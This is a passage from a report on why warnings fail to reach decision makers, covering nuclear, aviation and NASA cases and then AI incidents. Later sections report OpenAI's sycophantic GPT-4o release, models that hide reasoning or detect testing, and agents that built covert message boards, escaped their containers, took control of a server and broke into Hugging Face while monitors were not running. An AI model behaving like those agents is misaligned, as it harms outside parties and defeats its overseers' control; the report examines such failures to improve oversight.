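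Reporting channels can fail in the same ways. If an evaluator and an alignment researcher both take the 15% figure from the results database, the second reader adds as little protection as Ariane's second computer did. A hotline that nobody has called for a year may have stopped working, like the idle rudder part. *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability* (Paté‐Cornell, Dillon and Guikema, 2004) concludes that redundant components rarely fail independently, but that adding one generally still makes the system less likely to fail.

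Scott Sagan has collected exceptions, though. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warned that more guards could make the sites less secure.

One of his reasons is that an extra part may disable the others. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints his illustration, in which 40% of an aircraft's engine failures also destroy the remaining engines, for instance by starting a fire. If each engine had a 10% chance of failing per flight, an unrealistically high rate that keeps the numbers simple, a plane with one engine would be lost 10% of the time. With two engines, the risk would be 8.2%, made up of a 7.8% chance that at least one fails destructively and a 0.4% chance that both fail harmlessly. With three, it would rise to 11.5%,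 worse than with one, because the third engine adds another chance of destructive failure and helps only when the other two both fail harmlessly, which was already rare.

An alert system that sends forty false alarms a day could do similar damage in a lab, because staff may mute the whole feed, including alerts from systems that worked well before. The Merseyside station manager who wanted emails kept local feared something like this.

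### People who know that others are watching

Unlike redundant engines, people are aware of their backups, and Sagan argues that they may take less care when they expect somebody else to catch a problem, which he calls social shirking. In his model, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replies that no public data supported any such number, and tries milder ones. The table applies these assumptions to people watching for a hazard and gives the chance that at least one of them notices it.

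| People watching | Each extra person costs everyone 15 points (Sagan) | Each extra person makes everyone 15% less effective (Bunn) | Each extra person makes everyone 5% less effective (Bunn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A second watcher is worth having in every column of the table. Whether more watchers would help depends on a number that nobody has measured. Bunn thinks Sagan's version is less plausible because many sites employ large guard forces, and the people who run them evidently don't believe that guards become useless in groups of six. But those people could be wrong, as Sagan argued. Bunn's better suggestion is to collect data from the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage.

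It is seldom clear how much shirking contributed to a real failure. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed in 2004, apparently because somebody had installed switches upside down, even though more than 100 people had taken part in reviews. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the problem and recommends using fewer. That may be right, but if the reviewers all relied on the same wrong drawing, they would have missed the error however hard they worked.

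Both problems were present on 14 April 1994, when two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The helicopters carried transponders to identify them as friendly, the fighter pilots had to look at a target before firing, and a crew of 19 was supervising the area from a radar plane. But the helicopter crews did not know they had to change their transponder code when they entered the no-fly zone. The lead fighter pilot mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi aircraft and took an ambiguous reply from his wingman as confirmation.

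The radar plane's crew had seen the helicopters on their screens earlier that morning. One controller dealt with aircraft on their way to the zone and another with aircraft inside it, and nobody aboard stopped the attack. Scott Snook, an army officer who wrote a book about the shootdown, argues that having so many people on watch made it easier for each of them to assume that somebody else was tracking the helicopters. Assigning one controller to follow them for the whole flight would have made it clear who was responsible while keeping the others on watch.

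### Taking risks because there is a backup

Sagan also argues that people use up a safety margin once they have it, and he applies this to the Challenger launch. Each booster joint had two rubber seals, and on the night before the launch the engineers were worried about the first. A NASA official then reminded the contractor's managers about the second. All four senior managers stopped supporting a delay, but the cold had stiffened both seals.

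Vaughan explains the launch decision by what the engineers and managers had come to see as normal. Sagan thinks this doesn't explain why nobody asked for more time, or for a launch that afternoon, when the forecast was warmer. The backup seal convincingly explains at least why the managers changed their minds. Relying on it would have been sensible if the cold had affected only the first seal, but it affected both, so this was another common-cause failure.

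Confidence in backups can even lead people to reject a true warning. Downer writes that before the 747 flew into volcanic ash, airlines taught pilots that the instruments were faulty if all four engines seemed to have failed.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, built a computer simulation to see which of Sagan's three effects could make extra guards counterproductive. A shared cause of failure, here attackers who got themselves hired as guards, was enough to make them so. Shirking wasted effort and made the infiltration problem worse. Risk-taking did not backfire by itself, but it left the simulated site more exposed to failures from a shared cause. The simulation only works out the consequences of Sagan's ideas, so it is not evidence about how guards behave. Its results, like the arithmetic, suggest that shared causes deserve attention first.

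### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

Babcock & Wilcox (B&W) had built reactors for several US electricity companies, including one reactor at Davis-Besse in Ohio and two at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve at Davis-Besse opened correctly to lower the pressure but then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it. Operators judged the amount of water by the level in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure. In this kind of leak, that level rises while the reactor is losing water, so the operators interfered with the emergency pumps that were replacing the loss. No serious harm followed, because the reactor was running at only 9% of full power and somebody stopped the leak after about 20 minutes by closing a second valve.

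The incident was a very clear precursor. B&W and the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), both investigated it, but neither told the other plants what their operators should do if it happened again.

Devanney's *A Little Background* describes a memo of 1 November 1977 in which Joe Kelly, an engineer at B&W, suggested warning customers. Kelly worked in engineering, but Nuclear Services, under Don Hallman, was responsible for procedures and operator training. Frank Walters, who worked for Hallman, wrote back that the operators had done the right thing. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, who was in charge of emergency cooling, sent a much stronger memo. Dunn thought it "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the same event at full power would have uncovered the core. That August, Hallman asked another department whether Dunn's proposed instructions might cause a different problem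 by overfilling the system. B&W had still not passed the instructions on to its customers in March 1979.

Devanney blames a turf war and wilful misunderstanding. The two departments probably also had a real disagreement, because the industry had trained operators to fear overfilling the system, and Walters defended that training. The memos reached the right department, but its staff did not see their implications, and no one above both departments settled the argument.

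People outside B&W had noticed the same hazard. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, usually called the Kemeny Commission, found that an NRC official had pointed out the danger of operator error in January 1978. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, had analysed the misleading water level more than a year before the accident. The analysis went to B&W, the NRC and the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety. B&W took nine months to reply. Again, nobody told the companies running the reactors.

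On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. A light in the control room showed only that the controls had sent the valve a signal to close, but the operators believed it had closed. The company had installed the light because the valve had stuck open a year earlier, so its attempt to learn from that failure gave the operators a misleading channel. They saw the water level rise and cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages. The operators could not silence the trivial ones, and the printer that recorded the alarms fell more than an hour behind. Water escaped for over two hours, and about half the core melted. The Kemeny Commission concluded that the core would have survived, even with the valve open, if the operators had left the emergency pumps alone.

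At least three organisations had noticed the hazard, so redundancy had worked well at the start. But every warning then had to pass through B&W or the NRC to reach the operators. In the earlier example, two chains of four handovers deliver a finding 88% of the time. If they share the last handover, the figure falls to 83%, and even a hundred chains could not raise it above 90%, because the last person passes on only 90% of findings. B&W and the NRC were far less reliable than that in passing on this warning.

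It is less certain that a notice from B&W would have prevented the accident. NRC's *B&W Analyses of the September 24, 1977 Accident at Davis-Besse* shows that newspapers were already raising the question by July 1979. At Three Mile Island, analysts without a nuclear background screened reports about other plants. The reports could take months to reach the training department and then wait there for months more. The department gave one two-hour class a year on events elsewhere. A direct instruction from the manufacturer to leave the pumps running would have had a better chance of reaching the operators than a general account of Davis-Besse, which might well have sat unread.

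### How the nuclear industry added routes

In October 1979 the Kemeny Commission called for the nuclear industry to gather and analyse operating experience from all its plants. That December the power companies opened the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta. INPO and another industry group soon set up a system for reviewing events. Plants report what went wrong, and analysts screen the reports for anything that could be a precursor to an accident at another plant. They study the significant events and send every plant an account with recommended actions. When INPO's inspectors next visit a plant, they check what it has done about the recommendations.

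That last check matters because nobody at B&W had the job of asking, months after Kelly and Dunn sent their memos, whether operators had new instructions. The NRC also created an office, separate from its reactor licensing staff, to analyse operating data. After 1979 a lesson from one plant could therefore reach the others through the industry, the regulator or the manufacturer.

Power companies had a strong reason to cooperate, since an accident at one plant could turn the public and the regulator against all of them. Even so, the new channels could not make anyone act on a warning. In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving a lining less than a centimetre thick to hold back the pressure. The NRC had been sending out warnings about this kind of corrosion since the 1980s, and in 2001 it had warned about the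 kind of crack that caused the leak. The plant received those warnings, but its managers had left acid deposits on the lid for years, which hid the damage, and had got the NRC to agree to postpone an inspection by several weeks.

### Six weeks before TWA 514

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514, a Boeing 727, flew into a ridge in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, in cloud and rain. All 92 people aboard died. A controller had cleared the flight for its approach when it was about 44 miles from the airport, and the crew took this as permission to descend to 1,800 feet at once. The captain noticed that their chart gave 3,400 feet as the minimum for that stretch, but he decided that the clearance overrode the chart.

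Pilots and controllers understood the same phrase differently. Controllers expected pilots to stay at the charted height until it was safe to descend, while many pilots expected controllers not to clear them for an approach until it was safe. The National Transportation Safety Board split over who was responsible.

The investigation found that a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same clearance about six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same ridge. The crew reported the incident through an internal programme that United had recently started, and United warned its own pilots. United had done well by the standards of high-reliability theory, because its crew reported a near miss they could have kept to themselves, and the company understood the report and acted on it in time. But there was no regular way to pass the warning to TWA.

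The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting programme in 1975 and promised not to punish most of the people who used it. Pilots were wary because the same agency could suspend their licences. The FAA then asked NASA, which had no power over pilots, to receive the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what happened. Analysts with aviation experience read it and may phone the reporter for details. They then remove identifying details and return the section of the form that identifies the reporter to that person. If the hazard seems urgent, they alert whoever can fix it. The rest of the report goes into a database that anyone can search. The aviation agency normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, but crimes and accidents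 do not qualify.

The system is confidential rather than anonymous, which makes the reports more useful because analysts can ask the reporter questions before destroying the link to their identity. The reports cannot be used to measure how common a hazard is, since people choose whether to report. Nobody can say how many accidents the system has prevented, either. Crashes like that of TWA 514 became rarer in the years that followed, but American airlines were also fitting devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground.

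Both industries added routes outside the firm, although their failures had been different. B&W had not settled its internal argument, while United had handled the hazard well but left every other airline exposed to it. An outside route lets a warning get past a manager who thinks it unimportant, and it takes the lesson to companies that have never seen the hazard. It also tends to be more independent than another channel inside the company, where people share managers, records and commercial pressures.

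AI developers have benefited somewhat from a route of this kind, though they haven't organised one. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face intrusion prompted Anthropic to search its own tests. Under the incident rules in California and the EU, reports go to governments, so a rival with the same fault in its test machines may hear of it only if officials decide to pass it on.

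## Who should decide when specialists raise a warning?

The engineers at Babcock & Wilcox got their warning to the right department, but the people there disagreed with it and had the authority to leave it unanswered. For such cases, high-reliability theory recommends deference to expertise, which means that the person who knows most about the problem takes over the decision and returns that authority once the problem is over.

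This goes further than asking for advice, because a manager who consults an expert still makes the decision. Here the expert makes it, but does not take over the rest of the manager's job. In the weekend test, the engineer replacing the firewall could postpone testing until somebody shut the route to the internet. The engineer would have no say over whether the model was ready for release, and the manager would go back to running the schedule on Monday.

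### Waving off a landing

*Decision Dynamics in Two High Reliability Military Organizations* (Roberts, Stout and Halpern, 1994) describes how decisions on aircraft carriers migrate to someone with specific knowledge of the event. Things happen too fast on deck to report a problem up the ranks and wait for an order. The person who knows most may simply have served longer on the ship or in that job.

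As an aircraft approaches a carrier, a landing signal officer stands beside the deck and watches its height, speed and angle. This officer is also a pilot, often a fairly junior one. If the approach looks wrong, or a member of the deck crew reports that the landing area is not clear, the officer signals a wave-off. The pilot, even one who commands the whole air wing, must then climb away without first settling who is right. The officer's authority over that landing lasts a few seconds, after which the pilot flies round and tries again.

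A wave-off uses some time and fuel, but other warnings take much more of both to act on. Weick and Sutcliffe describe a seaman on the Carl Vinson who reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Officers diverted airborne aircraft to bases on land while the crew searched for the tool. The next day they commended the seaman at a ceremony on the flight deck.

The officers had evidently already accepted that a lost tool was reason enough to close the deck. Kroll and colleagues think this kind of prior agreement is decisive. Letting people raise concerns does not prevent an accident if managers can debate each one from scratch while facing what they would lose by stopping.

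### What airlines taught their crews

Airline captains used to have almost absolute authority, and junior crew members who saw a danger often only hinted at it. On 27 March 1977 two Boeing 747s collided in fog on a runway in Tenerife, killing 583 people. The KLM captain, one of his airline's most senior instructors, had started to take off without clearance. His flight engineer asked whether the Pan Am aircraft ahead had left the runway. The captain said it had, and the engineer did not press the point.

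In December 1978 a United Airlines DC-8 circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while the captain dealt with a landing gear problem. The other two crew members mentioned the fuel several times, but neither told him plainly that they had to land at once. The plane ran out of fuel and crashed in a suburb, killing ten people.

The National Transportation Safety Board responded by recommending that airlines teach captains to involve their crews and teach junior crew members to be assertive. NASA held a workshop on the subject in 1979, and United began a full training programme in 1981. Airlines now call this training crew resource management. Captains learn to explain their plans and ask for information, while junior crew members learn to state a problem, propose an action and speak more forcefully if nothing happens. Crews practise whole flights together in a simulator and discuss them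 afterwards.

This is weaker than a wave-off because the captain still has the final word. Many airlines have added a rule closer to a wave-off, which lets either pilot call for the crew to abandon a landing and requires the other to comply.

A 1994 Safety Board study suggests why captains needed the training as much as their juniors did. The Board reviewed 37 major accidents involving American airline crews between 1978 and 1990. The captain was flying in more than 80% of them, although captains and first officers usually share the flying about equally. Captains probably find it easier to correct first officers than first officers do to correct captains, though captains may also have kept the most difficult flights for themselves.

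*Team Training in the Skies* (Salas and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 58 studies of the training. Crews generally liked it, and it tended to improve their attitudes and their behaviour in the cockpit, but the studies could not establish whether it made flying safer. O'Connor and colleagues combined 16 evaluations in 2008 and found large effects on attitudes and behaviour, but again too little data on accidents.

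Fatal accidents are too rare to show easily whether the training prevents them. Suppose an airline makes 250,000 flights a year and, without the training, has an average of one fatal accident per million flights. It would expect two accidents over eight years, or one if the training halved the risk. But even if the training did nothing, the airline would have about a 41% chance of having at most one accident in those eight years. Fatal accidents have become much rarer since the 1970s, but aircraft, navigation and weather forecasting have also improved.

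Supporters of the training often cite United Flight 232. On 19 July 1989 an engine on the DC-10 broke apart and disabled the hydraulic systems that moved its control surfaces. Captain Alfred Haynes stayed in command but had Dennis Fitch, an off-duty United instructor travelling as a passenger, work the throttles of the two remaining engines, which were the only means of steering. The plane crashed while landing at Sioux City, but 184 of the 296 people aboard survived, and Haynes gave the training much of the credit.

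Decades of training have not made airline crews speak up automatically. In *Silence That May Kill*, Bienefeld and Grote (2012) surveyed more than 1,700 crew members at a European airline, who reported speaking up in only about half of the situations where they thought it was necessary.

### Columbia's missing pictures

Columbia's managers had days rather than seconds to decide. The shuttle was in orbit for 16 days, and engineers knew about the foam strike from the second day. The launch films did not show how badly the foam had damaged the left wing, so engineers wanted a military satellite or telescope to photograph it.

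The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) traced the three requests to the head of the group that analysed launch films, a manager at a contractor, and Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who helped lead the team assessing the damage. Rocha asked his own manager whether they could "petition (beg)" for outside help.

The first request led a manager to approach the Defense Department, which began to look into it. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team that ran the flight, heard that people were seeking pictures and tried to find out who had a formal requirement for them. She asked several managers but not the team assessing the damage. Nobody she asked knew of one, and NASA withdrew the request.

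Rocha's team took this as a considered refusal. They understood they had to show a mandatory need for the pictures, but they needed the pictures to find out how serious the damage was. Rocha wrote an email calling the decision "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)" and showed it to a colleague, but never sent it. He later said he had not wanted to go over his managers' heads.

Meanwhile, the risk looked smaller each time somebody described it. A computer model called Crater predicted that the foam could have gone right through the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, but the engineers discounted this result because Crater had exaggerated the damage in earlier tests with small objects. The foam was about 640 times the volume of the pieces in those tests, so the model's past errors were a poor guide. The engineers noted the difference in size at the bottom of a slide, under a heading that described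 the test data as conservative.

On 24 January they briefed a manager, who then told Ham's team that the tiles might have significant damage and that there was a lot of uncertainty, but that nobody had yet found a danger to the flight. Ham summed this up as no danger to the flight and nothing to do differently on this mission, leaving out the uncertainty and the possibility that a danger might still be found. Foam had hit shuttles many times before without disaster, and managers had come to see the damage as something to repair between flights, an example of the normalisation of deviance.

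The managers probably thought they were listening to an expert. They trusted an experienced engineer who was confident that the foam had not seriously damaged the tiles. He knew a lot about tiles, but the foam had struck the front edge of the wing, which was made of a different material, reinforced carbon. When investigators fired a similar piece of foam at a panel of this material in July 2003, it made a hole about 40 centimetres across.

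Deferring to the damage team's written conclusion would not have saved the crew either, because the team also concluded that the shuttle could land safely. But the team was right that it could not assess the damage without pictures, and NASA's managers should have deferred to that judgement. Turning the shuttle for the cameras might have interrupted some experiments, but that would have been a small loss compared with losing a shuttle and its crew. The Board found that a rescue by another shuttle, Atlantis, would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had discovered the damage early enough.

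The Board also noticed that NASA had required Rocha's team to show that the flight was unsafe, when engineers normally have to show that a flight is safe.

### The update that "felt" slightly off

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

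OpenAI checked the update in several ways before releasing it. Automated tests measured how the model answered fixed sets of questions. Safety tests, the main checks that could block a release, focused on malicious users. In an A/B test, OpenAI compared the reactions of a small number of customers using the new version with those of people using the old one. Experienced model designers also talked to the model to judge whether it behaved as it should, which the company calls a "vibe check".

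The automated tests generally looked good and customers seemed to like the update, but some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI trusted its numbers over the testers' impressions. It started the release on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

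For the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four said that customers in the A/B test were more likely to return to this version every day. A member of the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found the model too inclined to prolong conversations and too extravagant in its praise.

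The two accounts differ on how clearly the testers identified the problem. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the formal test results left out the discussion in that channel. In that case, the people who decided on the release received a vaguer warning than the team could have given.

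The numbers also deserved less weight than they seemed to. OpenAI had trained the model partly by rewarding it based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test then measured thumbs-up ratings, among other things. A model that had learned to flatter people would do well in both training and the test, so this was a common-cause failure. The expert testers were OpenAI's most independent check because they compared the model with a written description of good behaviour.

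The choice was harder before the release than it looks now. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, estimates that a company has perhaps hundreds of signals to check before a release, and points out that relying on personal impressions feels risky. Testers can also convince themselves that a good model is bad. However, OpenAI could have delayed the update for a few days to find out what was bothering the testers, without abandoning it.

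### Did the change hold?

OpenAI called the release a wrong decision. It promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception and personality, as possible reasons to block a release, and to do so based on qualitative signals even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before releases, give more weight to the expert testers and let some volunteers try new versions early.

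Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the rollback restored a version from late March that was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said publicly that the last couple of updates had this fault. OpenAI kept the March version as the default because it did not want to lose that version's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

The next major model was less sycophantic. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) gives GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 0.145 and GPT-5's main fast model 0.052, where lower is better. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the lower test score alone might have meant only that the model had learned to score well. The results from real conversations make it more likely that the model improved.

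But outsiders cannot tell from these figures whether OpenAI kept its promise about expert judgement. A sycophancy test measures the fault that testers last warned about, which is useful if that fault comes back, but there will be no test yet for the next unexpected fault. To check, outsiders would need a case in which the metrics looked good, the testers objected and OpenAI held the release back.

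In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports for the Associated Press that OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns behind the decision. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI was worried about unauthorised behaviour. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, says the model had also done badly on alignment tests and was more prone to deception than earlier models. The decision shows that OpenAI was willing to accept the downsides of not releasing a model, but in this case the test results supported the researchers' concerns.

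Later system cards do not settle the matter. The sections on health, hallucinations and alignment in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) have no heading for sycophancy, though the company may test for it under another name. Commercial pressure continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that included a goal of raising daily use by 5% before the end of the year.

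### When nobody is clearly the expert

It is also unclear which experts OpenAI should have listened to about GPT-4o. Its testers knew how a model ought to behave, but not necessarily how constant validation affects someone who is losing touch with reality. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes how the company later worked with more than 170 mental health experts on recognising and responding to distress. OpenAI could have consulted such people sooner, but clinicians had little experience of patients who talked to a chatbot for hours every day. When a hazard is new, several people may each have part of the relevant expertise.

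Experts can also give contradictory instructions. Kroll and colleagues mention a mid-air collision in which the outcome depended on whether pilots obeyed an automatic warning system or a human controller. On 1 July 2002 an airliner and a cargo plane were converging over Überlingen in Germany. The controller told the airliner to descend, and seconds later its collision-avoidance system told it to climb. The crew followed the controller. The cargo plane's crew also descended, as their own system had told them to. The planes collided, killing all 71 people on board. Both crews had deferred to expertise, but from different sources. Aviation authorities afterwards made it clearer that pilots must follow the automatic system.

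False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose that 5 of every 100 updates to a chatbot have a serious flaw that the metrics miss. Expert testers object to 4 of the flawed updates and to 12 of the 95 sound ones, so only 4 of their 16 objections (25%) are right. A manager who remembers the 12 false alarms may well stop listening, and would then release all 5 flawed updates instead of only the one the testers missed.

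Whether to act on such a warning depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If the testers are right a quarter of the time, and a delay would let OpenAI find and fix the flaw, delaying is worthwhile when a flawed release would do more than four times as much harm as the delay. Taking two days to investigate a chatbot's tone would probably meet that condition, but cancelling the update might not. This is a good reason to let specialists pause a release on weaker evidence than the company would need to cancel it.

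Giving every specialist the power to call a pause would multiply false alarms, just as adding channels does. If 20 reviewers each have an independent 10% chance of objecting to a safe model, at least one will object 88% of the time. A company therefore needs to decide in advance whose objection counts for which hazard, and what would end the pause.

Software companies already use a version of this to keep their services running, and Kroll and colleagues recommend it as an example. Engineers and managers agree on an "error budget", the amount of failure they will tolerate. A target of 99.9% availability allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Once a service has used up its budget, new features have to wait. Executives can often overrule this, but they must then explain why in a written review. Kroll and colleagues note that the budget does not remove office politics, since leaders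 have to commit to it first. It also depends on something engineers can measure, and they cannot measure a tester's unease.

### Specialists who doubt that a model can be released

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios article (Mills, 2026), draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that by November 2026 many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely, and that the models had become difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests.

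The employees disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal was to keep the most powerful models inside the companies. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared executives would put profit first.

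The companies did not reject the concerns. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. It also said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." That is a fair objection to the proposal, because unreleased models had caused some of the year's worst incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face. Specialists who can stop only a release may therefore act too late.

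Mills's sources were anonymous, and the article does not give the proportion of employees who held each view. Worried employees may also be more willing to talk to a reporter. So the article is good evidence of serious disagreement, but it cannot show what most specialists at either company thought.

Better tests may not resolve the disagreement. Researchers told Mills that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* reports that Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, had warned in September that models were getting better at telling when someone was watching them. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, managers can learn little from a good score about whether a worried researcher is wrong. They then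 face the same choice as with GPT-4o, but they might not be able to withdraw the new model after four days.

Deference to expertise gives no simple answer when specialists disagree about whether the problem has a solution. But it does suggest that a company should pay particular attention when they agree that they can't yet tell whether a model is safe, as Columbia's engineers agreed that they needed pictures. The company could then require its specialists to say what evidence would change their minds, and wait until someone has collected it.

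Even a specialist who knows exactly how likely an accident is has no special authority to decide how much danger other people should accept. Executives don't either, and they have more to gain from going ahead. Jackson thought OpenAI deserved credit for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, but argued that a private company should not make such a decision. If a government made it instead, it would still depend on the company's specialists for much of its information, so it would need to hear from them directly, including about what they could not find out.

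## Why did early warnings at OpenAI not stop the Hugging Face intrusion?

OpenAI staff saw AI agents access the internet without permission about six weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The company received at least two more warnings in between. Most of what outsiders know about how staff noticed these warnings, and which staff did, comes from a technical report OpenAI published on 26 August and its companion post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

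### Who knew what, and when

An agent is a copy of a model that works through a task using tools such as a web browser. OpenAI ran its agents in separate containers, which should have kept most of them off the internet and away from one another. But the agents fetched software from an internal server running a program called Artifactory. That server could reach the internet, and many agents shared one set of credentials for it.

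On 12 May an agent that could not find a file left a note on the server asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board. By 26 May some had found a way to make the server contact the internet for them. The table shows what people at OpenAI knew from then on. In ExploitGym, the test it mentions, a model tries to break into software through a specified flaw.

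| Date in 2026 | Team | What it knew | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | An agent was using the message board, and agents had reached the internet against the rules | OpenAI has not said |
| 27 June | On-call responders | Agents taking ExploitGym were using the server as a message board and as a way through the network | Advised that the test need not stop |
| 5–6 July | Incident responders and their leaders | The server had crashed, and agents had gained administrator control of it | Rebuilt the server, withdrew the shared credentials and blocked the known flaws |
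| 7 July | OpenAI has not said | The repairs were in place | Restarted the cybersecurity tests |
| 17 July | Staff who contacted Hugging Face as a customer | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | Asked whether it affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Security responders | A monitoring tool had flagged odd activity involving the server's credentials | Traced it to ExploitGym and began stopping the test |
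| 20 July | Security responders | The agents' files contained Hugging Face credentials | Contacted Hugging Face, found the connection and blocked the test |

In June, the on-call staff worked out that agents were leaving messages for one another and using the server to move around. They seem to have missed that agents had gained administrator rights on it the day before. Responders did not find the accounts and programs the agents had installed until July, after the agents had held those rights for nearly nine days.

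Eight days after on-call staff identified the message board, its existence and significance were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response", according to OpenAI. Rebuilding the server incidentally wiped the board. Agents reached the internet again less than two days after the rebuilt server came online, and later that day they started a new board by putting messages in folder names. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

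OpenAI's next alert, on 19 July, concerned a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own computers. Responders investigating it found Hugging Face credentials and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its break-in, and had found the name of OpenAI's server during its investigation. Each company had part of the explanation, and they connected the two incidents within a day of sharing their findings.

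OpenAI judges the earlier decisions differently in its two documents. The technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", which leaves open whether staff acted reasonably on what they knew. In the companion post, OpenAI says the same signals "should have triggered" one and admits to weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings. But the post omits the 27 June alert, so someone who read only the post would see the franker admission without learning of the decision that most needs explaining. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, reported the June alert, working from the technical report.

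### Sorting the missed steps

The four ways for hazard information to fail (fragmentation, inconsistency, delay and misunderstanding) fit some of these steps better than others.

The late-May sighting looks like a case of fragmented information, because the team had seen both the message board and the internet access, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board. However, OpenAI has not said which team it was or whether the team told anyone. If the team did report what it saw and the recipients thought it unimportant, the failure was in understanding the information rather than sharing it.

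Misunderstanding best describes what happened on 27 June. The alert arrived while the test was still running and reached people whose advice could have stopped the test. They correctly identified what the agents were doing but underestimated how serious it was. Fragmentation may have contributed, since they would have found it harder to let the test continue if they had known that agents had been reaching the internet for a month.

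In early July the leaders lacked information that others in the company had, which was another case of fragmentation. But they also seem to have misjudged the kind of problem they faced. They handled it competently as a break-in, taking the server offline, preserving the evidence and telling Artifactory's maker about the flaw. Closing the way in keeps out an ordinary intruder, but OpenAI then started a new round of tests with the same model, which had trained while the old message board was in use and could look for another way to do the same thing.

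Teams at OpenAI probably also had inconsistent information about the containers. OpenAI had designed them to be isolated, but from late May at least one team knew that they were not. OpenAI doesn't say whether anybody corrected the documents that other teams relied on. The repairs may have made the containers seem isolated again. On 6 July three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed, which would have reassured anyone who checked that day, much as an undamaged flight reassured the shuttle engineers.

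The eleven days from 8 to 19 July do not fit any of the four categories, because apparently nobody at OpenAI had noticed anything to pass on. The evidence was in the agents' written reasoning, which was often blunt. One agent wrote that the group was attacking an outside company with a leaked credential, "potentially outside intended scope". OpenAI had automatic monitors that read such reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. In October, METR reported wider gaps in the system OpenAI used in July to monitor its internal agents.

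All three automatic alerts responded to side effects of the agents' behaviour. A scan of the network triggered the alert in June, a server crash triggered the one on 5 July, and unusual activity involving credentials triggered the one on 19 July. Agents that produced less unusual activity or used less of the server's capacity might have gone unnoticed for longer.

### What outsiders were able to check

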